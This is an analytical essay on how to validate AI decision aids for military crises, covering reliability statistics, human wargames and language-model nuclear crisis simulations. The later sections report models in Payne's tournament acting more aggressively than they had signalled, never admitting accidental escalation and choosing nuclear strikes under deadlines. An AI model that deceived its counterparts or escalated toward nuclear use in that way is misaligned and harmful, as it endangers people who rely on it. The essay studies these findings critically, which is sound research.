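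Some regulators have limited the reliability that anyone may claim for software. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not let assessors assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a similar limit, but in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two replied that they had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it.

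### Adding a prior belief

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results. The standard method requires a complete prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible value of p is. Few assessors could defend such a distribution, and when the tests produce few or no failures, its exact shape can determine the answer.

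Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) present in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor makes one main statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands". Call the confidence θ and the failure rate ε. Many distributions fit this statement, and the method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the claim under test. If the claim is that the failure probability is below p, and the tests are clean, the worst case is that the system either fails at exactly the rate ε or is just bad enough to break the claim. After n clean demands, the assessor's confidence in the claim is then

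θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

A bad system is only slightly less likely than a good one to handle any single demand without failure, so each success raises confidence only a little. Zhao and colleagues used the formula to calculate how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatality to support the claim that they cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. The classical calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million miles. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than humans would need only 69 million, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

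The same formula gives these figures for an emergency aid, where the claim is a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and the prior belief concerns a rate of 1 in 100,000:

| Confidence before testing | Clean demands needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after five clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 | 10.04% |
| 50% | 2,973 | 50.1% |
| 90% | 755 | 90.04% |
| 95% | None | 95.02% |

Five demands without a failure barely change anyone's confidence in the decision aid. Almost all of that confidence has to come from the prior belief, so the basis for that belief matters a great deal.

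Zhao and colleagues suggest checking how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. They also suggest backing up the machine-learning parts with simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For example, a missile-warning aid might have a fixed rule that stops it from reporting an attack based on only one sensor. Such a rule could justify some confidence that a single faulty sensor won't cause a false alarm, but it wouldn't justify any confidence that the aid will detect a real attack.

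A developer's good reputation is only weak evidence that its next product will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n products made with a method have succeeded, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes that chance is 86%, and the figure applies only if the sixth product is similar to the first five. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects, and it is hard to see how to define such a measure for successive language models.

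Zhao and colleagues asked how far a clean record carries over to a new version, which matters for the Pentagon's policy of adopting new models within 30 days of release. Suppose the old version of the car has driven the 69 million failure-free miles it needed. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs another 19 million. If the assessor is 80% confident, the new version needs about 170 million, more than the old one did, because the assessor has no separate reason to trust it.

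A commander may care more about whether the aid will work next time than about its failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest defensible probability that software will handle its next m demands. The worst-case distribution for that question differs from the one used for the table above, and an assessor who uses the wrong one will be too optimistic.

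### When real attacks are rare

Even an aid with well-measured error rates can be wrong nearly every time it reports an attack. Suppose 1 alert in 100,000 is a real attack, and the aid detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other alerts. In ten million alerts, it would detect 99 of the 100 real attacks and give about 100,000 false alarms. Only about 1 in 1,000 of its attack reports would be correct.

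The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows the true rate. In 1979 and 1980 the US system held about 2,500 routine conferences a year on sensor readings. If each counts as an alert, the assumption implies one attack every 40 years. The aid's report of an attack still raises the probability of one a hundredfold, which may justify checking other sensors but not much more. An officer who knows only that the aid is "99% accurate" could easily believe that an attack is almost certain.

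False alarms make up a smaller share of alerts in triage because serious injuries are common in a disaster. If one casualty in five needs immediate surgery, an aid with the same error rates is right about 96% of the time when it flags someone for immediate surgery.

A second sensor helps enormously if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If it has the same error rates, only 1% of the false alarms will pass both checks. The table assumes that the system reports an attack only when all its sensors agree:

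| Sensors | Attacks reported, out of 100 | False reports in ten million alerts | Chance that a report is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, independent | 98 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Three, independent | 97 | 10 | 9 in 10 |
| Two, with a tenth of false alarms from a shared fault | 98 | 10,800 | 1 in 110 |
| Two, with all errors shared | 99 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A fault that causes only a tenth of each sensor's false alarms, but affects both sensors at once, removes about nine tenths of the gain from requiring them to agree. A third sensor with the same fault would hardly help, because it would raise the same false alarms. Requiring agreement also means missing a few more attacks.

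Separately written programs don't always fail independently, though developers have often hoped they would. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately still make mistakes on the same cases. Testing can't easily rule out these shared failures. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a tester who ran them for a century would probably never see it happen.

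AI models have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate the shared faults, because the study measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for all three models, so even forecasters with nothing else in common would show some correlation. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites other studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

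*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much correlated errors reduce the value of adding forecasters. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten copies of a small open model had a correlation of 0.70, so they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies did no better. Mixing different models reduced the correlation to 0.40, at which ten forecasters are worth about 2.2. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the models look more alike than they would on sensor data. Still, agreement from a second model is much weaker evidence than agreement from a radar, because a radar does not learn from the same text.

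### Repeated runs of one scenario

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a tester might run one crisis scenario 3,000 times and count 3,000 failure-free demands. The rule of three does not apply to this count because the runs share the same facts, wording and reference answer. If the scenario is easy for the model, all 3,000 will succeed.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, identifies two sources of uncertainty in a test score: the model's randomness on each question and the choice of questions. Repeating each question reduces the first but not the second. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, even endless repetition removes only two thirds of the variance. A tester who uses a single scenario learns nothing about how the model's performance varies across scenarios.

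Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models. If a tester runs each scenario m times and the results within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the number of runs divided by 1 + ρ(m − 1). With 30 scenarios, 100 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 59 independent demands, so a test with no failures bounds the failure rate at 5% instead of 0.1%. Testers can't estimate ρ from such a test, because they need failures to see whether failures cluster. The cautious choice is to count 30 demands, one per scenario, which gives a bound of nearly 10%.

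Different scenarios can also be too similar to count as independent tests. Miller found that on one reading test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the shared passages made the error bars three times as wide. Writing 50 variations on one Taiwan crisis creates the same problem. Real demands can overlap too. The false alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 came from the same chip, so they are hardly two independent tests of the warning system.

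The usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, are unreliable in small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points. If an aid succeeds in five out of five trials, the standard formula gives an error of zero, which wrongly implies that the aid will never fail.

Repeated runs are still useful because they measure consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency as separate from accuracy, and reports that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across 15 models. An aid that recommends evacuation on half its runs and staying put on the other half has a serious fault that a tester can find without knowing which answer is right.

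*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who suspects that the tests may be correlated. Failure-free tests raise this assessor's confidence at first but eventually lower it. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should have failed several times in a million. If it hasn't, the tests may all be easy, or the method of checking the answers may be missing failures. The effect disappears if the assessor has good reason to think that the software might contain no faults, which is a reasonable hope for a very simple reactor shutdown system but not for a language model.

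### Simulated demands

A developer may argue that testing doesn't require real demands, because a simulator can produce three million different missile alerts over a weekend. If the aid handles them all correctly, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a million.

The arithmetic is correct, but the bound applies only to the kinds of alerts the simulator generates. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but argued that the main doubt had moved to the test equipment and the means of judging the answers. In a simulated crisis, the designer decides both what happens and which response is correct. A simulator built before 1983 would probably not have included sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The Japanese radiation drills supplied the kind of release data that the real accident cut off.

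The mix of cases also matters, as it did for Patriot in Iraq. Importance sampling, which concentrates simulated runs on situations where failure is likely, reduces the number of runs needed but still requires a model of how often each situation occurs.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a way to bound the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure they have not yet seen. The bound stays valid even if they check it after every test and stop when they like the result. But the method still needs test inputs drawn from the system's real use, or a known relationship between the test inputs and real ones. The researchers tried it on records of people working with coding agents, which exist in large numbers, but no such collection exists for nuclear alerts.

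Suppose a share q of real demands differs from anything in the simulator in a way that matters. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommended cautiously assuming that a system fails whenever an assumption behind its design does not hold. On that basis, the aid's real failure rate could be as high as q plus its failure rate on the simulated cases. If q is 5%, no number of simulated runs can bring this upper bound below 5%.

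That would be a large improvement on the 45% that five real alarms can support, so simulation is worth having if q is small. Engineers may be able to argue that q is small for sensor faults, because they can list most of the ways an instrument breaks. For a military crisis, they would have to compare the simulator with real crises and count how many fall outside its range. If they compared five and all fitted, the rule for clean demands would apply again, and q could still be as high as 45%.

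## Wargames with human players

In a wargame, people play the leaders or commanders in a conflict, and their decisions shape what happens next. A simulator can generate millions of alerts, but it doesn't include officers who might believe a false one. This matters because several of the failures since 1979 depended on what officers believed.

In one Arctic wargame, from November 2025, fifteen defence attachés and military representatives from 12 countries played NATO, and an AI model played Russia. In the scenario, written by George Mason University's National Security Institute, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort has anchored near Svalbard, in waters where Norway holds the economic rights. The game had five turns (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In each turn, the NATO players had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority, and if they couldn't, the alliance took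 no action. A gamemaster introduced new intelligence between moves. Many games also have umpires who adjudicate, which means deciding what each move achieves, such as how many ships an air strike sinks. In a debrief afterwards, players explain why they acted as they did.

Militaries use games to train officers and to answer questions. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) note that analysts increasingly design games for repeated play so they can draw inferences from the results. A game used to test a decision aid needs the same design.

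### How a game could test an aid

Researchers would put many comparable teams through the same crisis and vary only the advice. Rautenbach (2025) proposes in *Play to prevent* varying whether players have AI decision support. Researchers could also give some teams a deliberately faulty aid. They would assign teams at random so that the most experienced players don't all end up with the working aid.

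The arm with the faulty aid matters because a decent aid fails too rarely for its failures to show up in a few afternoons of play. It also gives the researchers a reference answer. If they plant a false report of a missile launch, nobody can dispute that it is false, whereas experts may disagree about how to respond to a blockade. The researchers could put radar data that contradict the report in the players' folders and count how many teams check them before acting. They would also record how long each team takes, how far it escalates and how confident its members feel.

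Suppose that 30% of teams without an aid make a serious mistake, that a working aid reduces this to 10%, and that a faulty one raises it to 70%. If the aid is wrong on a share f of occasions, teams that use it will make mistakes at a rate of

0.1(1 − f) + 0.7f

which is below 30% only if f is below one third. The percentages are invented, but a game could measure all three. It could not measure f, which has to come from other evidence. In the earlier example of a warning aid facing very rare attacks, only 1 in 1,000 of its attack reports was correct, so f for those reports would be 99.9%.

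### The predictive record

Using wargames to validate a decision aid assumes that people in a game behave roughly as they would in a real crisis. Historians can check this a little by comparing older games with later events.

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, fought Japan many times in wargames. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in World War II, told the college in 1960 that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise", according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. His remark is usually quoted with an exception for kamikaze attacks.

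The games did anticipate a good deal. In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) credits them with an enormous and perhaps decisive part in the Navy's transformation before 1941. Players kept losing aircraft at a very high rate, and the Navy prepared to train enough pilots, while Japan did not. Bombs kept disabling carriers, so the Navy built flight decks that crews could repair quickly. A game in 1933 showed that the fleet would have to seize island bases on its way across the Pacific.

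The main gap was the submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping, which no game included on a large scale. Friedman suggests that this was because the games assumed powerful neutrals, especially Britain, that would affect how the United States could fight. The fleet also did not always learn what the games had shown. Risky Japanese torpedo attacks at night were common in the games, yet Powers, in the *International Journal of Naval History*, writes that the Allied ships at Guadalcanal faced a kind of fight they did not expect.

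The Chief of Naval Operations revised the Pacific war plan because of the 1933 game, Friedman writes in another essay for the Hoover Institution. In 1934 the Navy moved the college into its school system, and the gamers lost most of their influence over policy. But they had already taught the officers who would fight World War II. When the United States entered the war, all but one of the Navy's admirals had attended the college.

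The US Navy's interwar games are less impressive as prediction than Nimitz made them sound, because two decades of play produced many imaginary wars and people remember the ones that resembled the real war. Problems that recurred under different players and scenarios, such as the loss of pilots, are better evidence of the games' value. Japan's navy also played wargames, but its officers came to use the results as evidence, according to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, which describes the Japanese games as increasingly deterministic.

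The Sigma games, which US officials played in the Pentagon from 1962 to 1967, were closer to a forecast. Sigma I-64, in April 1964, tested whether bombing North Vietnam could save the South. Ford, a CIA officer who was there, describes the outcome in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. The North had suffered heavily but was still fighting, and the United States had to choose between a much wider war, which players feared would bring in China, and a retreat that would damage its prestige. More senior officials played a second version that September, with a similar result. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, reports that a team under General Earle Wheeler played Hanoi and answered the bombing by sending more troops south. Within months the United States had begun sustained bombing, and Hanoi responded much as Wheeler's team had.

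The players missed some things. Two CIA participants complained after the April game that others had badly underestimated public and congressional opinion at home. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the organisers of the 1966 game had the same complaint about the US team. China never entered the war as it had in Korea.

Some officials took the results seriously. Undersecretary of State George Ball cited a Sigma game when he argued against bombing, and CIA director John McCone also became more doubtful. But the Air Force chief, Curtis LeMay, accused the organisers of rigging the game, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara dismissed the series. Ford saw no sign that the April game affected planning. Robert Johnson, the State Department official who led a related study, later said that policymakers felt they had no alternative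 and admitted that his committee hadn't found one either.

It is also unclear how much of the foresight came from playing the game. In March 1964, weeks before Sigma I-64, Johnson's working group of intelligence officers had already concluded in writing that the bombing would not work and that the North would escalate in response. Intelligence officers then sat on several of the game's teams. The forecast may have been good because these people understood Vietnam, in which case the game mainly served to make generals debate them.

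Nuclear crisis games are harder to score because nobody has fought the war they depict. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied the records of 26 US games from 1958 to 1972 and found that senior officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, a restraint real leaders have also shown since 1945. Players mentioned fear of retaliation in 12 games, doubts about military usefulness in nine, damage to reputation in eight and ethics in only three.

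That match is weak evidence, though. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, points out that Pauly's article and its appendix describe most scenarios in a few words, so readers can't tell whether the players had any reason to consider a nuclear strike. Restraint would not be surprising in a crisis over Poland that NATO only watched. Ludvik also finds roughly a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. He accepts the finding that senior officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games, so results from testing a command aid on students may not apply to officials.

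The people who needed to learn from these games often played in them. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played crisis games designed by the economist Thomas Schelling, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that it showed how realistic the games were. Proud Prophet, a 1983 game, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Rautenbach writes that this shocked the participants and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that anyone could control nuclear escalation.

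### Repeated games as experiments

Most of these games had different scenarios and players each time, so nobody can tell what caused a difference in outcome. Experimental wargames keep the scenario the same and change one thing between games.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, recruited 580 players in 115 teams, at places ranging from the US Naval War College to universities in several countries. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", whose nuclear-armed neighbour was stirring up a revolt in a border region and, in a second scenario, invaded. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could probably disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, and whether it learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against it. Teams chose from sixteen actions and wrote a plan, and then each player filled in a survey.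 Teams had no opponent and no umpire, which made their plans easy to compare.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. In the second scenario, 21% of teams that had the cyber weapon but faced no cyber threat used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of teams that had the weapon and faced the threat, and none of the teams without the weapon. Each group had about 29 teams, so the gap between 21% and 11% is only about three teams. The difference between teams with the weapon and teams without it is more convincing.

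The surveys and written plans are more relevant to decision aids. The briefings on the players' own weapon and on the threat to them used nearly the same hedged wording, but players tended to trust the weapon and sometimes played down the threat. Over 30% of the teams that had no such weapon still wrote one into their plans for the second scenario. Players might treat an aid's welcome and unwelcome assessments just as unevenly, even if the aid expressed the same confidence in both. Some teams that feared losing control of their missiles also chose to automate the launch decision, which the nuclear powers' promises of human control are supposed to rule out.

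Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used a more abstract online game, SIGNAL, to test whether having more types of weapon makes nuclear use more likely. Three players build cities, gather resources and defend territory over five rounds, and two of them have nuclear weapons. In 209 games these were all high-yield weapons, and in 216 games the two players also had low-yield ones and weapons that knock out electronics.

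The extra weapons raised the odds of escalation by 2%, which is not statistically significant. The regression's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about a third lower to 57% higher, so the 425 games could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Players also knew which round was the last, when nobody could retaliate. Excluding that round raised the estimate to 24%, still not significant. When Reddie and Goldblum put similar choices to people in a survey, the extra weapons did significantly increase escalation. If survey answers differ this much from behaviour in a game, asking officers whether they would follow an aid's advice is a poor substitute for watching them.

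### How many games a test needs

Suppose a trial has ten teams per arm, and no team without the aid makes a certain disastrous mistake. If four of the ten teams with a faulty aid make it, the chance of a gap this large arising by luck is 9% by Fisher's exact test. With five mistakes, the chance falls to 3%, below the usual limit of 5%. For the trial to have an 80% chance of showing at least five mistakes, the aid would have to mislead about 58% of all teams. Ten games per arm would therefore probably miss an aid that leads a third of teams to make the mistake.

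With larger samples, the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of teams per arm and p is the average share of teams that make the mistake. The table uses p = 50%, the least favourable case.

| Teams per arm | Detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 10 | 63 percentage points |
| 29 | 37 percentage points |
| 100 | 20 percentage points |
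| 400 | 10 percentage points |

Detailed games are rarely run this many times. CSIS's *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict* (2024) ran its Taiwan game 15 times, which would allow seven or eight games per arm if split between two arms. Each Sigma game took almost 1,000 hours of work, so twenty would take about 20,000 hours. A team in the cyber game needed only an afternoon, but its players had a short briefing booklet, while Sigma's players had the government's own experts.

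Researchers can get more information from each session by planting several errors or by using a finer measure than success or failure, such as how many minutes a team takes to check a second source. But several errors in one session aren't independent tests, because a team that notices one error will probably distrust the aid afterwards.

### Stakes and designers' assumptions

Players know that nobody will die. Schelling thought they could become so absorbed that the crisis seemed real, but a three-hour session in a seminar room is unlikely to frighten anyone the way the Vincennes crew were frightened. The difference between arms would still be informative if the lack of fear affected every arm equally, but it may not, because frightened people might rely on an aid more than calm people do, or ignore it.

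Games also tend to pull players towards action. A real government can wait for weeks, but players have come to act, and the organisers have given them a list of possible actions. SIGNAL's regression implies that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of the games where only high-yield ones were available, whereas 9% of the cyber teams used nuclear weapons in their second scenario. Neither figure is a usable estimate of what a president would do. SIGNAL, for example, rewarded the highest score and recruited some of its players through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

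Designers' assumptions shape results even when the designers are careful. Schneider and colleagues made their cyber weapon stronger than a real one is likely to be, so that if it had no effect, weaker ones probably wouldn't either. That was sensible for their purpose, but the 21% therefore applies to a scenario with an unusually strong cyber weapon. Someone designing a test of a decision aid makes a similar choice when deciding how plausible the aid's false advice should look.

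### An AI model as the adversary

In the Arctic game, ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, chose Russia's moves. The institute's prompt gave weights to Russian institutions and penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest in Russia. An AI adversary does much the same job as a forecasting aid, because both must predict what the other side would do.

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged the model good at applying pressure short of war. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned Arctic oil exports and staged media footage, and the NATO players disagreed about whether to back off. But the specialists thought the model was more measured than the Kremlin would be. It never made a nuclear threat, and it escalated step by step whatever NATO did. Wolfe attributes some of this caution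 to the prompt's penalty for escalation, so the game partly tested its designers' idea of Russia.

The institute played the game only once, with no human team playing Russia for comparison, so the result can't show whether the model was better or worse than the people it might replace. Wolfe acknowledges that the accuracy of such behaviour is inherently difficult to validate. Games played entirely by language models provide more evidence about the models than about people. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that games should include AI systems because officials will use such systems in real crises, but that researchers need to calibrate the AI players first.

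The Arctic game exposed two errors by the model. The model cited a maritime safety convention as the legal basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone", and the Latvian attaché pointed out during play that the convention does not allow one. The model also offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. The gamemaster was supposed to catch factual impossibilities, but both errors reached the players.

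### Failures of process

A single game is enough to show that a failure can happen. Panda and Reddie therefore see much of a game's value in how and why players decide, including which intelligence they discount, and consider the debrief essential. If one team orders a strike because nobody knew who was supposed to check the target, the organisers have learned something useful even without estimating how likely that failure is.

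Several of the earlier failures were of this sort. A game that gave a tense crew one ambiguous aircraft and the Vincennes displays might have shown how easily an operator could mistake a climb for a descent. If players representing NORAD and SAC had sat in separate rooms, a false message on SAC's screen would have prompted a phone call, and NORAD's players would have found that they couldn't see what they were sending. A game without release data might have shown officials at Fukushima that they had no plan for using a map that showed direction but no dose. Organisers could have followed a target file like Minab's from desk to desk to see whether an analyst's note reached the commander. For the Chinese ship, they could have added an invented cargo to an intelligence report to see whether anyone asked for the source.

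The designer of a game needs to imagine only the false output, not its cause. A false launch report looks much the same to a duty officer whether it comes from a failing chip, a test scenario or sunlight reflected off clouds, and a game can show whether the officer checks another sensor before waking the president. But a game could not have found the failing chip, the sunlight on the clouds or the overly broad missile criteria in Patriot's software.

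## Simulated crises played by AI models

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that language models can play hundreds of wargames in a few hours, whereas people need months to play a few dozen. Models are poor substitutes for frightened officers, but they are now part of systems such as Maven, so validating such an aid requires knowing how its model behaves in a crisis.

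### Early studies

Three studies from 2024 set the approach for this research, using models that their developers have since replaced. In one, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in a wargame. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated and some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern, which makes safeguards hard to design.

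Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they could be. The models' answers shifted when the scenario changed, but did not vary meaningfully with the opponent's characteristics. This insensitivity to the opponent is worrying in a forecasting aid, because its forecasts should depend on who the adversary is.

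Shrivastava and colleagues studied consistency. Rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running the same prompt again, changed the models' decisions.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, thought earlier studies couldn't show how reputations form during a long crisis because they relied too much on single decisions or simplified payoffs. In his tournament, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. One country resembled the United States around 1960, with more warheads and a cautious president. The other resembled the Soviet Union, with a larger army and an unpredictable leader.

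In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action that could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions of the actions.

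The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two values, with some exceptions for empty threats. A side won the game by taking a five-point lead. A game could also end if one side surrendered, if both launched all-out nuclear attacks in the same turn, or if time ran out.

The models misled each other through their signals. In low-level moves, Claude's action matched its signal 84% of the time. In the middle range, which includes nuclear demonstrations and tactical strikes, it acted more aggressively than it had signaled 70% of the time. Opponents could see this record but did not adjust to it. Across all levels combined, Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

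For a forecasting aid, the predictions are more relevant, because each one can be checked against the opponent's actual move. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of that move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. This is a loose standard, since 50 points is the gap between border incursions and all-out conventional war. For each model, between 6% and 11% of predictions were at least 200 points too low. The models were also predicting the moves of other models, not of human leaders.

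Payne also included random accidents. Once a side had chosen to announce that it was considering nuclear weapons, or anything more severe, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would raise its action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been a mistake, even though the prompt invited it to consider doing so. Opponents, who unlike the US officers in 1980 had no sensor data to check, treated the accidents as deliberate.

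No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most conciliatory action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times (about 7% of moves). Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

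The rules may explain much of it. A side lost territory if it conceded more than its opponent, and the players could not end a game with a negotiated settlement. The scenario texts also discouraged concessions. One said that backing down would start a cascade of defections by allies, and another said that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". A model that followed these instructions had little reason to concede, regardless of its training.

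### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against other models but won three quarters of its games with a deadline. Claude did better in the open-ended games than in those with a deadline.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
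|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In games with no fixed end, GPT-5.2 avoided escalation and slowly lost ground, and its opponents came to predict this. But in one game over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 of 12 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

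The samples are small, and a gap as large as the one between 0 of 4 and 6 of 8 would arise by chance about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The evidence that GPT-5.2's own behaviour changed is somewhat stronger. Against other models, it chose an action at least as severe as a tactical nuclear strike in one of four open-ended games and in all eight deadline games, a gap that would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

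The deadline may not be the only cause, because Payne used different scenarios for games with deadlines and open-ended games. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the model's country or government faced destruction, a threat that none of the open-ended scenarios included. But GPT-5.2 also won all four of its games in the other two deadline scenarios, so the threat cannot be the whole explanation. To isolate the deadline's effect, a researcher would have to run the same scenario with and without it.

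If the effect is real, it matters a great deal for testing, because a nuclear alert always comes with a deadline. An evaluator who had seen only GPT-5.2's open-ended games would have considered it the safest of the three models. Payne concludes that testers should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and the opponent. They also need to watch how games end. A model that won with a nuclear strike on the last turn never faced retaliation, as in the last round of SIGNAL, the game with human players. Some of the escalation may therefore come from the artificial ending.

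### The 95% figure

News outlets widely quoted a 95% figure from Payne's tournament but disagreed about what it measured. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) said that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* specified that tactical weapons were used in 20 of 21. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), from Payne's own university, referred to signalling in its headline and said in the text that the models had threatened nuclear strikes.

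The paper gives 95% for two different things. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In the same number of games, at least one side reached what Payne calls the threshold of tactical nuclear use, and most of the headlines are based on this figure. The one game that did not reach it was GPT-5.2 against itself, which never went beyond signalling. Payne also wrote in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a plain summary for the university, that tactical nuclear weapons were deployed in almost all games.

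This second figure counts every action with a value above 450, and two of those actions are only threats: targeting the opponent's cities while demanding surrender, and preparing a strategic strike as a last warning. Payne notes three cases in which a side made such a threat without anyone having used a nuclear weapon. The paper does not give the number of games with an actual nuclear strike, which may therefore be slightly lower than 20.

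All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, twice because an accident raised GPT-5.2's choice to the maximum. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only escalate and that Payne's totals mix them with the models' own choices. It also points out that no model chose an action at or above the tactical threshold in more than 11% of its moves. The share of games that reached the threshold can still be 95%, because one such move by either side, over many turns, is enough for a game to count.

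### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson expected to see similar escalation when they ran their own game. It placed two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over an old border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

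The two sets of games differ in at least two ways:

| | Models set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Models describe moves freely | League and Dawson's first two versions: no war | League and Dawson's third version: nuclear use |
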